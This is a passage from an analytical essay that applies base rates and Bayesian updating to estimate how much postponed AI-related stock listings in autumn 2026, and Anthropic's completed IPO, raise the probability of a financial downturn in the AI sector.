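A forecaster using this rule at the end of each year would have correctly warned of two out of three turns and given false alarms in four out of about 40 other years, which gives a likelihood ratio of between 6 and 7. The rule would have missed the turn that began in 2007, because the average gain in 2006 was only 12%.

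With a threshold of 30%, all four false alarms disappear. But a perfect threshold is easy to find after seeing the results. The ratio is also fragile, since it would halve if one of the two correct warnings had been a miss. Given the weaker results for IPO waves and for the share of equity in new issues, a ratio of 2 to 3 is more reasonable for a very hot IPO market. That is still better than any ratio the record supports for withdrawals.

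However, a hot market is a poor guide to when a turn will come. Lowry and Schwert's results imply that large first-day gains usually bring more listings in the next few months, so the boom may continue for some time. After the 1998 warning, the Nasdaq more than doubled before it peaked. Buyers also remained keen after the peak in 2000. The average first-day gain fell from 93% in the first quarter to 36% in the second (Westenberg, 2000), but that was still far above the normal level.

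### How much three turns can establish

Three turns are too few to rule much out. A sign that comes before half of all turns would still have a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of coming before none of the three. Even if withdrawals had clearly come too late all three times, that record would be compatible, at the usual 5% level, with withdrawals coming first in up to 63% of turns. The actual evidence on withdrawals is weaker still, because only the 2000 turn has good dated counts.

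It is just as hard to prove that a sign works. A sign that appeared before four out of four turns could still have a true success rate as low as 47%.

A researcher can choose between withdrawals, completed IPOs, first-day gains, venture investment and down rounds, and can set different thresholds and periods for each. With so many possible tests and only three or four turns to match, some combination will fit perfectly by luck. A sign deserves more trust if someone proposed it before the latest turn and it then worked. Baker and Wurgler's measure failed that test.

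Confidential filing also makes 2000 a weaker guide to the next turn, because withdrawals might become public later even if companies abandon their listing plans just as quickly.

The count of false alarms is more informative, but it is also biased, and four between 2004 and 2025 is probably too low. The four cases above came from press reports and well-known slowdowns. Journalists pay most attention to cancelled IPOs when shares are already falling, so surges in cancellations during calmer markets may have gone largely unnoticed.

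## How to turn base rates into a probability

If AI companies postponed listings 2.4 times as often before a turn as at other times, one postponement would raise the probability of a turn from 15% to about 30%. Four postponements with the same cause would raise it only a little further, but a forecaster who treats them as unrelated will arrive at about 85%. The method has six steps:

1. Fix the event and the period.
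2. Choose a reference class.
3. Take the starting probability from the base rate.
4. Estimate the likelihood ratio of the sign.
5. Update the starting probability.
6. Record the forecast, and score it when the period ends.

The examples below start with a 15% probability of a turn, as defined by the combined test, within twelve months. That figure comes from past turns and earlier industry booms.

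The period matters because some signs are useful only over certain periods. High valuations predict low long-run returns fairly well but are useless for predicting short-run returns, according to The Economist's *How to spot a bubble*. CEIBS's *Is the stock market really in an "AI bubble"?* recounts that the hedge fund manager Julian Robertson foresaw the dot-com bubble but closed his fund just before it burst.

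The event also has to be separate from the sign. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, suggests that a panel of five news organisations could decide whether a bubble has popped. Alarming articles about a postponed listing could then count as both the sign and part of the outcome.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 15% chance is the same as odds of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 0.176. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is:

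odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a particular AI company would postpone its listing in 60% of cases before a turn and in 25% of cases otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 25, or 2.4. If the company postpones:

0.176 × 2.4 = 0.424

0.424 ÷ 1.424 = 30%

The same calculation can be done by counting cases. Out of 400 comparable years, 60 come before a turn, and the company postpones its listing in 36 of them. It also postpones in 85 of the other 340. Of the 121 postponements, 36 (30%) come before a turn and 85 are false alarms.

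The 60% is the share of turns that follow a postponement, and the 30% is the share of postponements that come before a turn. Two such figures are easy to confuse, but they can be far apart. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, senior citizens accounted for 57% of deaths in 2000, but most senior citizens survived the year.

If the company lists on time instead, the ratio is 40 ÷ 75, or 0.53, and the probability of a turn falls from 15% to 9%. A forecaster who would raise the probability after a postponement has to lower it after an on-time listing.

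Even strong evidence can leave a rare event unlikely. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5%. A positive test result is about 50 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, but it raises the probability to only 20%. Every sign of a financial turn is much weaker evidence than that test result.

The table shows how the updated probability depends on the two inputs.

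| Starting probability | Ratio of 1.2 | Ratio of 2.4 | Ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 21% | 36% |
| 15% | 17% | 30% | 47% |
| 25% | 29% | 44% | 63% |

The 1.2 column is probably the most realistic for a postponed listing, because in past episodes such news added little information once the fall in share prices was known. A sign would need a ratio of about 5.7 to raise the probability of a turn from 15% to 50%.

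The ratio depends on the 25% as much as on the 60%. If the company would postpone in half of ordinary cases, the ratio drops from 2.4 to 1.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Here the competitor is an ordinary market correction, and a postponement does little to undermine it because companies often postpone in corrections too.

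A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. The starting probability of 15% already reflects the doubling of AI shares, so the doubling can't be used again as a sign. A forecaster who has raised the probability because chip shares fell needs a new ratio for the postponement. That ratio should compare how often companies postpone after such a fall when a turn is coming with how often they do so when one isn't.

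### Several postponements at once

Suppose four AI companies postpone their listings within a few weeks. If we treat the delays as independent, we multiply the odds by 2.4 four times. The combined ratio is 33, which raises the odds to 5.9 and the probability to 85%.

Treating each postponed listing as separate evidence of a financial turn would be correct only if nothing but the turn linked the companies' decisions. One market fall can stop several listings, so a second postponement is unsurprising after the first and is weak evidence of a turn.

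When signs are related, each new ratio has to take the earlier signs into account. If the four companies always postpone together, the last three postponements add nothing and the probability stays at 30%. If instead, once one company has postponed, each of the others has a 90% chance of postponing when a turn is coming and an 80% chance when it isn't, each extra postponement has a ratio of 1.125. All four postponements then raise the probability to 38%.

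Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends using logarithms to compare the strength of evidence, because multiplying likelihood ratios then becomes adding their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, each of the last three postponements provides about an eighth as much evidence as the first.

The right figure for real companies lies between the figures for full independence and complete dependence. For each month's filings, Bernstein compared the share that companies later withdrew with the Nasdaq's return over about the next two months. The correlation was −0.44, or −0.34 before 2000, where −1 would mean the two always moved in exactly opposite directions.

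Clusters can also happen by chance. If 12 companies each have an independent 20% chance of withdrawing their listings, the probabilities that none, one, two or three withdraw are 7%, 21%, 28% and 24%. Before rounding, these add up to about 79%, so four or more withdraw about 21% of the time. Four withdrawn listings could therefore occur in an ordinary period.

A shared shock changes the pattern of withdrawals. Suppose the market falls in a quarter of all periods, and each company has a 50% chance of withdrawing in those periods and a 10% chance in the others. The average chance is still 20%.

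| Withdrawals among 12 companies | Independent decisions | With a shared market shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 21% |
| Four or more | 21% | 25% |
| Six or more | 2% | 15% |
| Eight or more | 0.06% | 5% |

The chance of four or more withdrawals barely changes, but quiet periods and large clusters become much more common. Someone who assumes independence would think six withdrawals had a one-in-fifty chance and needed a dramatic explanation. With the shared shock, six withdrawals happen about once in every six or seven periods.

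These shock figures are invented and fairly extreme. Bernstein's results imply withdrawal rates of about 26% for companies that filed just before the worst markets and 15% for the rest. At those rates, the chance that four or more of the 12 companies withdraw is 38% in a bad market and 9% otherwise. So four or more withdrawals would be good evidence of a recent market fall, but much weaker evidence of a turn.

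### The outside view

One way to judge a postponed listing is to start with what happened in similar cases, which is called the outside view. Many people would instead study the company, including its losses, its rivals and what its chief executive has said. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) call this the inside view in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. They argue that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and that forecasts built on plans and scenarios come out too optimistic.

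In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman describes working on a textbook with a team that expected to finish in about two years. A colleague then compared the team with others that had attempted similar work, and the comparison suggested a far worse result. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the comparison's accuracy in this case a fluke, and claims only that a well-chosen reference class puts a forecast in roughly the right range.

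*Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) summarises the researcher Bent Flyvbjerg's data on 16,000 large construction and technology projects. Only 47.9% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. Planners now use such records to correct their estimates. *The outside view* (Collins) gives London's Crossrail railway and the Edinburgh tram as examples.

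A forecaster who takes the outside view can still use the details of a case. In Kahneman's example of guessing a woman's height, the average for women in her city is a good start, but the guess should go up if her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes similar advice from the American Planning Association, which encourages planners to use reference classes in addition to their traditional methods.

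Taking an inside view usually makes project planners too optimistic, but it can also lead forecasters to overestimate the chance of a crash. A detailed story about how one cancelled listing will cut off funding to the whole industry becomes less likely with each added step, even if the steps make it more convincing.

### Which companies to compare with AI laboratories

A forecast like this needs two reference classes. The first is past booms, which give the starting probability of a turn. The second is companies comparable to the one that postponed its listing, which show how often such companies postpone when no turn follows.

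Only the ordinary rate changes in the table. The starting probability stays at 15%, and the assumed chance that a company abandons or postpones its listing before a turn stays at 60%.

| Reference class | Ordinary rate | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US companies that file publicly | 20% | 3.0 | 35% |
| Venture-backed technology companies | 17% | 3.5 | 38% |
| Very large companies that need a lot of capital | 40%, invented | 1.5 | 21% |

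The first two rates come from the long-run record of withdrawals. They leave out companies that postponed and later listed, so the true rates of delay must be higher. If half of all companies that file in ordinary times postpone or withdraw, the ratio for the first row is 1.2 and the updated probability is only 17%.

The third class is the closest match for an AI laboratory. A very large company can often raise money privately, as Cerebras did, instead of accepting a poor price, and reporters follow its plans so closely that even a short delay becomes news. Both are reasons to expect frequent delays, but there are too few such companies to measure how often delays happen.

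Suppose a forecaster found ten of them, and four had postponed with no turn following. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, which would put the updated probability anywhere from 47% down to 13%.

A small class may also contain no postponements. A rate of zero would make the likelihood ratio infinite, and one postponement would then prove that a turn was coming. Mauboussin and Callahan mention a standard fix, Laplace smoothing, which replaces zero with 1 ÷ (N + 2), where N is the number of cases. If none of ten cases had a postponement, the rate would become 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%.

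The cutoff for the class is another source of error. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* lists seven US companies that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within about a decade. Nvidia took eight years, but almost all of its growth came in two years near the end, from a base of about $28 billion. If the class started at $28 billion, Nvidia would look much faster. Similarly, raising the minimum size for a "very large" company could remove one or two postponements and greatly change the rate.

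Using the same 60% for all three classes is also unrealistic, because companies that often postpone in good times probably do so even more often before a turn. If very large companies postponed in 80% of cases before a turn, their ratio would be 2 and the updated probability would be 26%.

The best protection is to choose the reference classes before calculating anything and to publish the result for each. If a single figure is needed, a forecaster can combine the class that fits best with the one that has the best data. Averaging 40% and 20% gives an ordinary rate of 30%. With the original 60%, that again gives a ratio of 2 and a probability of 26%. Because one of those rates is invented, the answer can't be more precise than "about a quarter". It would be lower for someone who had already allowed for a fall in share prices.

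### The objection that AI has no precedent

Some people would reject all these comparisons. David Yoffie, a Harvard Business School professor quoted in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026), says of Anthropic that "no company in history has grown so big, so fast". If he is right, the record of ordinary companies may be a poor guide to Anthropic.

Mauboussin and Callahan faced the same difficulty when they examined OpenAI's sales forecast. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI expected revenue to rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. Mauboussin and Callahan looked at almost 18,900 five-year periods for US public companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion. Average growth was 7% a year, and no company had grown as fast as OpenAI planned. Smoothing this count of zero gives a starting probability below 0.1%.

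They judged that the true chance was higher than the base rate, because ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months and OpenAI expected its sales to grow by about 250% in 2025. In a follow-up for Morgan Stanley, they accept that past results do not rule out OpenAI's plan. But they also point out that there have been many disruptive innovations since 1950, so their sample already includes companies that once seemed unprecedented.

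The objection is weaker for a financial turn than for one company's sales. A turn depends on how much investors will pay and how much money they have, and past booms provide evidence about both even if the technology was different. Software was a young industry when its shares passed the doubling test in 1978, and they went on to rise.

A forecaster who rejects every comparison with past cases will probably take a number from the companies' plans or from a persuasive story about a crash. AI companies are new enough that nobody knows how they usually behave. This is a good reason to give a wider range and keep likelihood ratios closer to 1, but it doesn't justify a confident forecast in either direction.

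The objection is reasonable where AI companies differ from earlier startups in a way that changes how much a sign reveals. Few earlier startups had backers as rich as Amazon and Nvidia, which could keep a laboratory going after a failed listing. A postponement may therefore reveal less about an AI laboratory than about a company without such backers.

### What the news leaves out

A company that lists on schedule gets less attention than one that unexpectedly postpones. Suppose five AI companies plan to list, and two postpone while three list on schedule. For simplicity, assume their decisions are independent and use the earlier ratios of 2.4 for a postponement and 0.53 for a listing on schedule. Someone who hears only about the two postponements would raise the probability of a financial turn from 15% to 50%, while someone who counts all five companies would lower it to 13%.

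The remedy is to list the companies due to go public before any of them postpones, and then follow every one. Each postponement also generates many articles, so ten articles that compare the same delay to the dot-com bust count as one delay. Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2022) found in *Crash Narratives* that stories about past crashes spread widely once they appear in the news.

Financial journalists warn of crashes far more often than crashes happen. *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026) quotes the Financial Times on a study of 170 years of coverage by Marco Grotteria, Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis. On average, the articles implied about a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, around four times the historical frequency. The implied chance never fell below 12%. Bubble warnings appeared in every month of the period, so the mere existence of a warning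 has a likelihood ratio of 1.

An unusual number of warnings may still be informative. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* that the three economists used a language model to analyse about 796,000 articles from The Economist. Their index gave a 94% probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash and 97% in September 2026. Grotteria thinks what matters is whether journalists "are warning louder than usual", and that they now are.

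*New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), published by London Business School, reports a 97% probability that AI shares were in a bubble. Two other methods in the same study gave only about 40%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026), which cites the magazine Computing. Because a bubble can last for years, neither figure can be used as the probability of a turn within twelve months.

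### Signs chosen after the fact

Suppose a commentator watches ten unrelated signs, each with a 25% chance of appearing in an ordinary year. At least one will appear in 94% of ordinary years. If the commentator writes only about whichever sign appears, readers will see a warning almost every year, and each warning will seem to have a ratio of 2.4. But the evidence is that at least one of ten signs appeared, which is nearly certain before a turn and almost as likely otherwise. That evidence has a ratio of 1.06, which moves the probability only from 15% to 16%.

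Commentators have treated both delayed and successful AI listings as warnings. In June 2026, Duprey argued that OpenAI's postponed listing might be the most serious warning so far (*OpenAI's IPO Delay Could Be the Biggest Warning Yet for AI Investors*, 2026). In November, the fund manager Owen Lamont put the chance that US shares were in an AI bubble at 70%. He said that a successful Anthropic IPO would be one of three conditions for being sure (Lichtenberg, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*, 2026).

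The two views are compatible, because a successful listing may show that prices are too high, while a postponement may show that they have begun to fall. But if completing a particular listing makes a turn within twelve months more likely, failing to complete it must make a turn in the same period less likely. A forecaster should decide before the outcome is known whether each result would raise or lower the probability.

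In January, Lamont said that three of his four bubble signs were present and that the fourth, companies selling large amounts of new stock, was not. By November, US companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares in twelve months. But SpaceX, which his method counted at its full market value, accounted for $2.2 trillion of that, and without it the total was $192 billion. Lamont said that one company was not enough for a wave of issuance, but added that waves might look concentrated in a market dominated by a few giants. A forecaster who names a sign in advance, as Lamont did, also needs to set a threshold for it and a rule for cases like SpaceX.

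### Recording and scoring the forecast

A useful record of a forecast includes the date, the event, the period, the reference classes, the likelihood ratio and the final probability. It should also include what would change the forecast, and by how much. Without such a record, a forecaster who said "30%" in October could later sincerely misremember having expected a turn or having dismissed one.

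The Brier score is a common way to measure a forecast's accuracy. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if a turn comes | Score if none comes |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |

If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% can expect an average Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who reaches 85% by treating four related postponements as independent can expect 0.51, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

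One outcome can't show whose forecast was better, since a turn will sometimes follow a well-reasoned forecast of 15%. Turns are so rare that it could take decades to see enough of them to judge a forecaster's record. A quicker test is to score forecasts on related questions, such as whether a named company will list by a certain date or whether the number of funding rounds will fall next quarter. A forecaster who scores well on these may still be unable to predict a turn, but poor scores are a reason to distrust their likelihood ratios.

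Forecasters don't need to do the full calculation each time a company postpones its listing. Mauboussin and Callahan report that in a large forecasting tournament, about 2% of one team's participants were consistently exceptional. According to Philip Tetlock, one of the team's leaders, these people were comfortable with numbers but did not formally use Bayes' rule. They changed their forecasts often and in proportion to the evidence. For one more postponed listing, that would usually mean a change of a few percentage points.

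## The postponed AI listings of autumn 2026

One AI company and at least three suppliers of power or data centres postponed or abandoned stock market listings between September 12 and October 9, 2026. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic completed the largest IPO on record while share prices were falling. Together, these events raise the probability of a financial turn within twelve months from 15% to 20–27%. The fall in chip shares since early October is stronger evidence, and a forecast made on December 5 should be about 30%.

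### The delayed companies

| Company | Type | Date of delay | Stage reached | Reason given or reported | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI company | September 12 | Confidential filing | AI safety | Expects to list in the first half of 2027 |
| Holtec | Supplier: nuclear power | September 17 | Roadshow | Market conditions | Said it would keep its filing open |
| SB Energy | Supplier: data centres | By September 22 | Sounding out investors | Investors balked | In October, considering December or 2027 |
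| Oura | Neither: smart rings | About the end of September | Planned listing | Unclear | No new date known |
| EG Group | Neither: petrol stations | By early October | Planned listing | Unclear | No new date known |
| Firmus | Supplier: data centres | October 9 | Offer to Australian investors | Poor demand and volatile markets | Withdrawn |
| DayOne | Supplier: data centres | Autumn | Planned listing | Unclear | No new date known |

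Of the companies that postponed listings, only OpenAI develops AI models. Grice (2026), in *Since SpaceX’s debut, hopes of a blockbuster IPO season*, groups Oura and EG Group with Holtec and SB Energy. Counting all four as AI companies would exaggerate the trouble in AI. The delays at Oura and EG Group suggest that AI was not the only problem.

The delays at SB Energy and OpenAI are not separate pieces of evidence, because the two companies are closely connected. SB Energy belongs to SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, and is developing a huge data centre project in Ohio for OpenAI, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. An investor who doubts that OpenAI can pay for its data centres therefore has a reason to avoid both companies.

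Holtec came closer to listing than the other American companies. It began its roadshow on September 8, offering 50 million shares at $15 to $18, and stopped on September 17, according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec postpones planned stock market launch* (2026). That was the roadshow's eighth trading day, about when companies normally set their price. The banks would have had a good idea of the orders by then, so weak demand at $15 is the most likely explanation.

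OpenAI stopped much earlier, with only a confidential draft filed, so the 20% withdrawal rate for public filings fits it poorly.

### How far to believe the stated reasons

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a 2026 listing would come at an "ill-advised moment" because of concerns about AI safety, according to a Fortune headline in Hetzscholdt's *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO* (2026). This reason has some support, since Altman had already backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for AI companies to slow development of more powerful models, as reported in The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

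But OpenAI was considering the same delay eleven weeks earlier for a different reason. On June 25, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might wait until 2027 because technology shares were volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). The expected date had hardly changed by December, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) still put the listing in 2027.

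*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. OpenAI would have faced close questions about that gap if it had published a prospectus.

None of this shows that the safety concerns were insincere. A company can have several reasons to delay, each sufficient on its own. But the June report suggests that OpenAI might not have listed in 2026 even without safety concerns, so the delay still deserves some weight as financial evidence.

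Holtec cited only market conditions, but its chief executive, Kris Singh, told the Financial Times that the market had turned against AI data centres and that Holtec's business, "rightly or wrongly, is viewed as connected" to them. This explanation is plausible but also convenient for management.

Four days after the postponement, Holtec disclosed that a fuel assembly had tilted while workers were loading the reactor at its Palisades plant in Michigan. Loading had stopped, and Holtec needed a regulator's approval for its plan to retrieve the assembly. *Holtec Postponed Its IPO* (Moltzen, 2026) also describes violations of radiation-protection rules at the plant and delays to its restart. Moltzen does not say when the assembly tilted, so the incident may not have affected the decision to postpone. But Holtec had problems that a stronger market for AI shares would not have solved.

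*Nvidia-Backed Firmus Confirms IPO Withdrawal After Weak Demand* (Holloway, 2026) attributes Firmus's withdrawal to poor demand and market volatility. This explanation is easier to believe, because a company gains little from letting people think that investors did not want its shares.

Oura's case is harder to interpret because its offer was reportedly oversubscribed. Demand could still have been weak, because investors often inflate their orders and many may have bid lower prices than Oura hoped for.

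A delay can easily look like a shortage of money. In July 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, told some investors that they would not be signing agreements for its second funding round as planned. According to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Reportedly Suspends Funding Round Ahead of IPO* (2026), Bloomberg's sources linked the pause partly to founder Liang Wenfeng's frustration over online reports of his comments to earlier investors. DeepSeek had been seeking a pre-money valuation of at least $70.8 billion, about 42% above the $50 billion valuation in its first round.

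A company whose investors were losing interest would be unlikely to ask for such an increase. Still, the sources were anonymous and said only that the leak was part of the reason. Chip shares also fell by a fifth that month. The pause is best not counted as a financial warning, although a weak market may have contributed to it.

A company's actions after postponing a listing are often more informative than the reason it gives. OpenAI kept trying to raise money privately, so it still wanted capital. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore's account of Financial Times reporting. At that rate, the $122 billion round from early 2026 would cover about nine quarters of losses, if OpenAI received all of the money and had no other spending. OpenAI is therefore closer to Cerebras, which could afford to wait, than to WeWork, which could not. However, its commitments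 to pay for data centres could make the money run out considerably sooner.

### Anthropic's IPO

On November 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the offer to 980 million shares. The sale raised $81.3 billion, of which $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The original offer would have raised $61 billion at the middle of its price range.

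| Date | Share price | Compared with the $83 offer price | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | – | $1.5 trillion |
| November 19, opening trade | $111.50 | +34% | $2.0 trillion |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% | $1.7 trillion |
| November 20, during trading | about $86 | +4% | $1.5 trillion |
| November 23–27, lowest price | $73.85 | −11% | $1.3 trillion |
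| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% | $1.9 trillion |

The opening price comes from Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the first close from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The November 20 price comes from Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026). The last two rows come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a news summary that cites CNBC.

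The values in the last column assume about 18 billion shares. That number fits Landymore's valuation of $1.5 trillion at the offer price and Constantin's of more than $2 trillion at the opening price. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) puts the value at over $1.3 trillion when the shares traded at around $97. This is lower than 18 billion shares would give, probably because it leaves out shares that staff and others have a right to acquire.

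Anthropic's last private round, in the spring, valued it at $965 billion, including the $65 billion it raised. The comparable IPO valuation, before the new money, was about $1.41 trillion, roughly 46% higher after half a year. Assuming the number of shares otherwise stayed the same, the spring investors paid about $57 a share and were still about 30% ahead at the low of $73.85. Most of the unicorns that listed in 2025 did so below an earlier private valuation, so Anthropic did much better than is normal.

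Tangermann reports that observers originally expected a valuation of $2 trillion for Anthropic, a third more than it achieved at the offer price. That expectation makes the listing look worse, but it is a poor benchmark because nobody had committed to buy at that price. OpenAI's reduced target likewise looks like a failure partly because its first target was so high.

Anthropic went public in a bad market. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the first day of trading because of worries about AI. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, and the index had lost about 4% between then and the eve of the IPO, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026). Anthropic was still able to raise its price in those weeks, so investors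 had not stopped buying new AI shares altogether.

However, some of the demand may have had little to do with confidence in AI. Nasdaq changed its rules in May so that some very large companies can join the Nasdaq-100 index soon after listing. Funds that track the index then have to buy the shares at any price, and other investors may buy first to sell to them. The offer was also only about 5% of the company, so the price reflects what the keenest buyers would pay.

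Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price on November 24, but within a week they had closed 28% above it. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the fall "the real price discovery", while three brokers remained positive. A forecaster who had changed a twelve-month forecast because of the fall would soon have had to reverse it.

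### OpenAI's unfinished funding round

OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and later cut both figures. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reports that OpenAI gave investors until October 30 to commit, and that some reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. The company had secured about $11 billion by early November, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes reported on December 1 that the round was still open.

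The reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion is post-money. If OpenAI raises the full $20 billion, its share price will still be roughly 44% higher than in its previous full round.

The round is weaker evidence of demand than the $11 billion suggests. Dina reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates will probably be the largest backers, and that the terms would let OpenAI rent new data centre capacity in the Gulf. An investor that hopes to gain a customer may accept a higher price than one that wants only a financial return. OpenAI also plans to offer shares to wealthy individuals, who usually have less power to negotiate than large funds.

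On the other hand, Anthropic's IPO may itself have made the round harder to complete. The two companies draw on similar investors, so OpenAI wanted to finish first, but it didn't. One investor in both told the Financial Times that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". OpenAI's difficulties may show that investors with limited money preferred its rival. They can't show that money for AI had run out, because Anthropic received more from its IPO than all US AI companies had raised in venture funding during the third quarter.

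### SpaceX and SoftBank's bonds

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June IPO at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. According to Grice, its shares rose about 19% on the first day but then declined for months, to around $159 in early October. Grice describes a "pop and drop" pattern in which investors rush to sell soon after a heavily oversubscribed IPO. Such declines are common after large technology listings, and SpaceX is an imperfect guide to AI because it also runs a large rocket business. Still, the fall in its share price probably made buyers warier of the next big listing.

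Grice's other example is Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots. Its shares rose 460% in their first session in Shanghai and then fell by 46.7%. If the fall is measured from the end of that session, investors who bought at that point lost nearly half their money, but the shares were still worth about three times their IPO price, so the company had sold them too cheaply.

Goswami (2026), in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*, reports healthy demand in September for SoftBank's junk bonds, which pay high interest because the borrower has a low credit rating. Bloomberg put early demand at more than $20 billion. SoftBank was borrowing to pay for its investment in OpenAI, and news of SB Energy's delay came the same week.

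SoftBank has to repay its bondholders before its shareholders get anything, and it owns many other companies that it could sell. A lender can therefore be comfortable with SoftBank's bonds while thinking that SB Energy, which had no data centres in operation yet, is worth far less than the $50 billion it reportedly wanted. Goswami concludes that the main AI investments were holding up while smaller deals further down the chain looked fragile. That fits the September delays well, but it fits OpenAI's trouble in October less well.

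### AI doubts, interest rates or a falling market

In the past, companies mostly abandoned their listings after share prices had fallen. But the Nasdaq set a record on October 6, after OpenAI, Holtec, SB Energy and Oura had delayed their listings and three days before Firmus withdrew, so a general fall in share prices can't explain those decisions.

AI-related shares had been weaker. The chip index lost a fifth of its value in July and was still about 10% below its June record when the Nasdaq reached a new high. Investors could therefore have been more cautious about data centres while still paying record prices for technology companies in general. Renaissance Capital's analysts, quoted by Grice, blamed sellers who had set "price expectations that look too high for today's choppier market" after a strong second quarter.

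Share prices then fell. By October 30 the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record, and by November 20 the chip index had lost 36% since October 6. A forecaster who took the September delays as a warning about AI shares would soon have been proved right. This is the strongest evidence so far that postponed listings can be an early sign, because earlier clusters of postponements came only after prices had dropped by almost a fifth or more.

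This is still only one case, and some of the later fall had causes that no investor studying Holtec or SB Energy in September could have known about, including Huang's resignation. At the end of October, several large technology companies also announced spending plans below analysts' forecasts, according to HedgeCo.Net, and Alphabet's shares fell 12% in a day after its results. In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, which raised fears of stricter regulation. The September investors may have anticipated weaker spending on data centres or may just have been lucky.

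Higher interest rates could produce much the same pattern. A profit of $100 expected in ten years is worth $61 today if investors want a return of 5% a year, but $56 if they want 6%, a drop of 9%. The same change lowers the value of a profit expected next year by only about 1%. Data centre developers and AI laboratories expect most of their profits years from now, so higher rates hurt them more than they hurt most companies. They also have to borrow or raise large sums before those profits arrive.

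If rates were the main cause, companies outside AI should have suffered too, especially those with a lot of debt. EG Group's delay fits that explanation, because the company sells petrol and is heavily indebted. But demand for SoftBank's bonds was strong, and a shortage of credit should have hit such a risky borrower early. Credit may have tightened later. In late October, Dina cited a Wall Street Journal article that called a shortage of cheap money the new bottleneck in building AI infrastructure.

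Chip shares fell about twice as far as the Nasdaq in October. This points only weakly towards AI, because chip shares usually rise and fall more than the market.

The causes of the postponements probably changed over the autumn. In September, investors mainly objected to the prices that data centre and power companies wanted. From late October, a wider fall in technology shares also made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Higher interest rates could have contributed to both, but these listings don't show by how much. Anthropic's success suggests that investors were still choosing between companies in November.

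### Applying the method

The calculation starts with a 15% chance of a turn within twelve months, the estimate for early autumn before any of these delays. It counts four delays, by OpenAI, Holtec, SB Energy and Firmus, and one completed listing, by Anthropic. It leaves out Oura and EG Group because they aren't in the AI sector, and DayOne because the date and reason for its delay are unclear.

Both reference classes and the assumption that 60% of companies would delay before a turn come from the previous section. Because the delays are related, only the first gets the full likelihood ratio, and the other three get 1.125 each.

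| Step | All US companies that file publicly | Very large companies that need a lot of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rate of delay | 20% | 40%, invented |
| Ratio for the first delay | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Ratio for the other three delays together | 1.42 | 1.42 |
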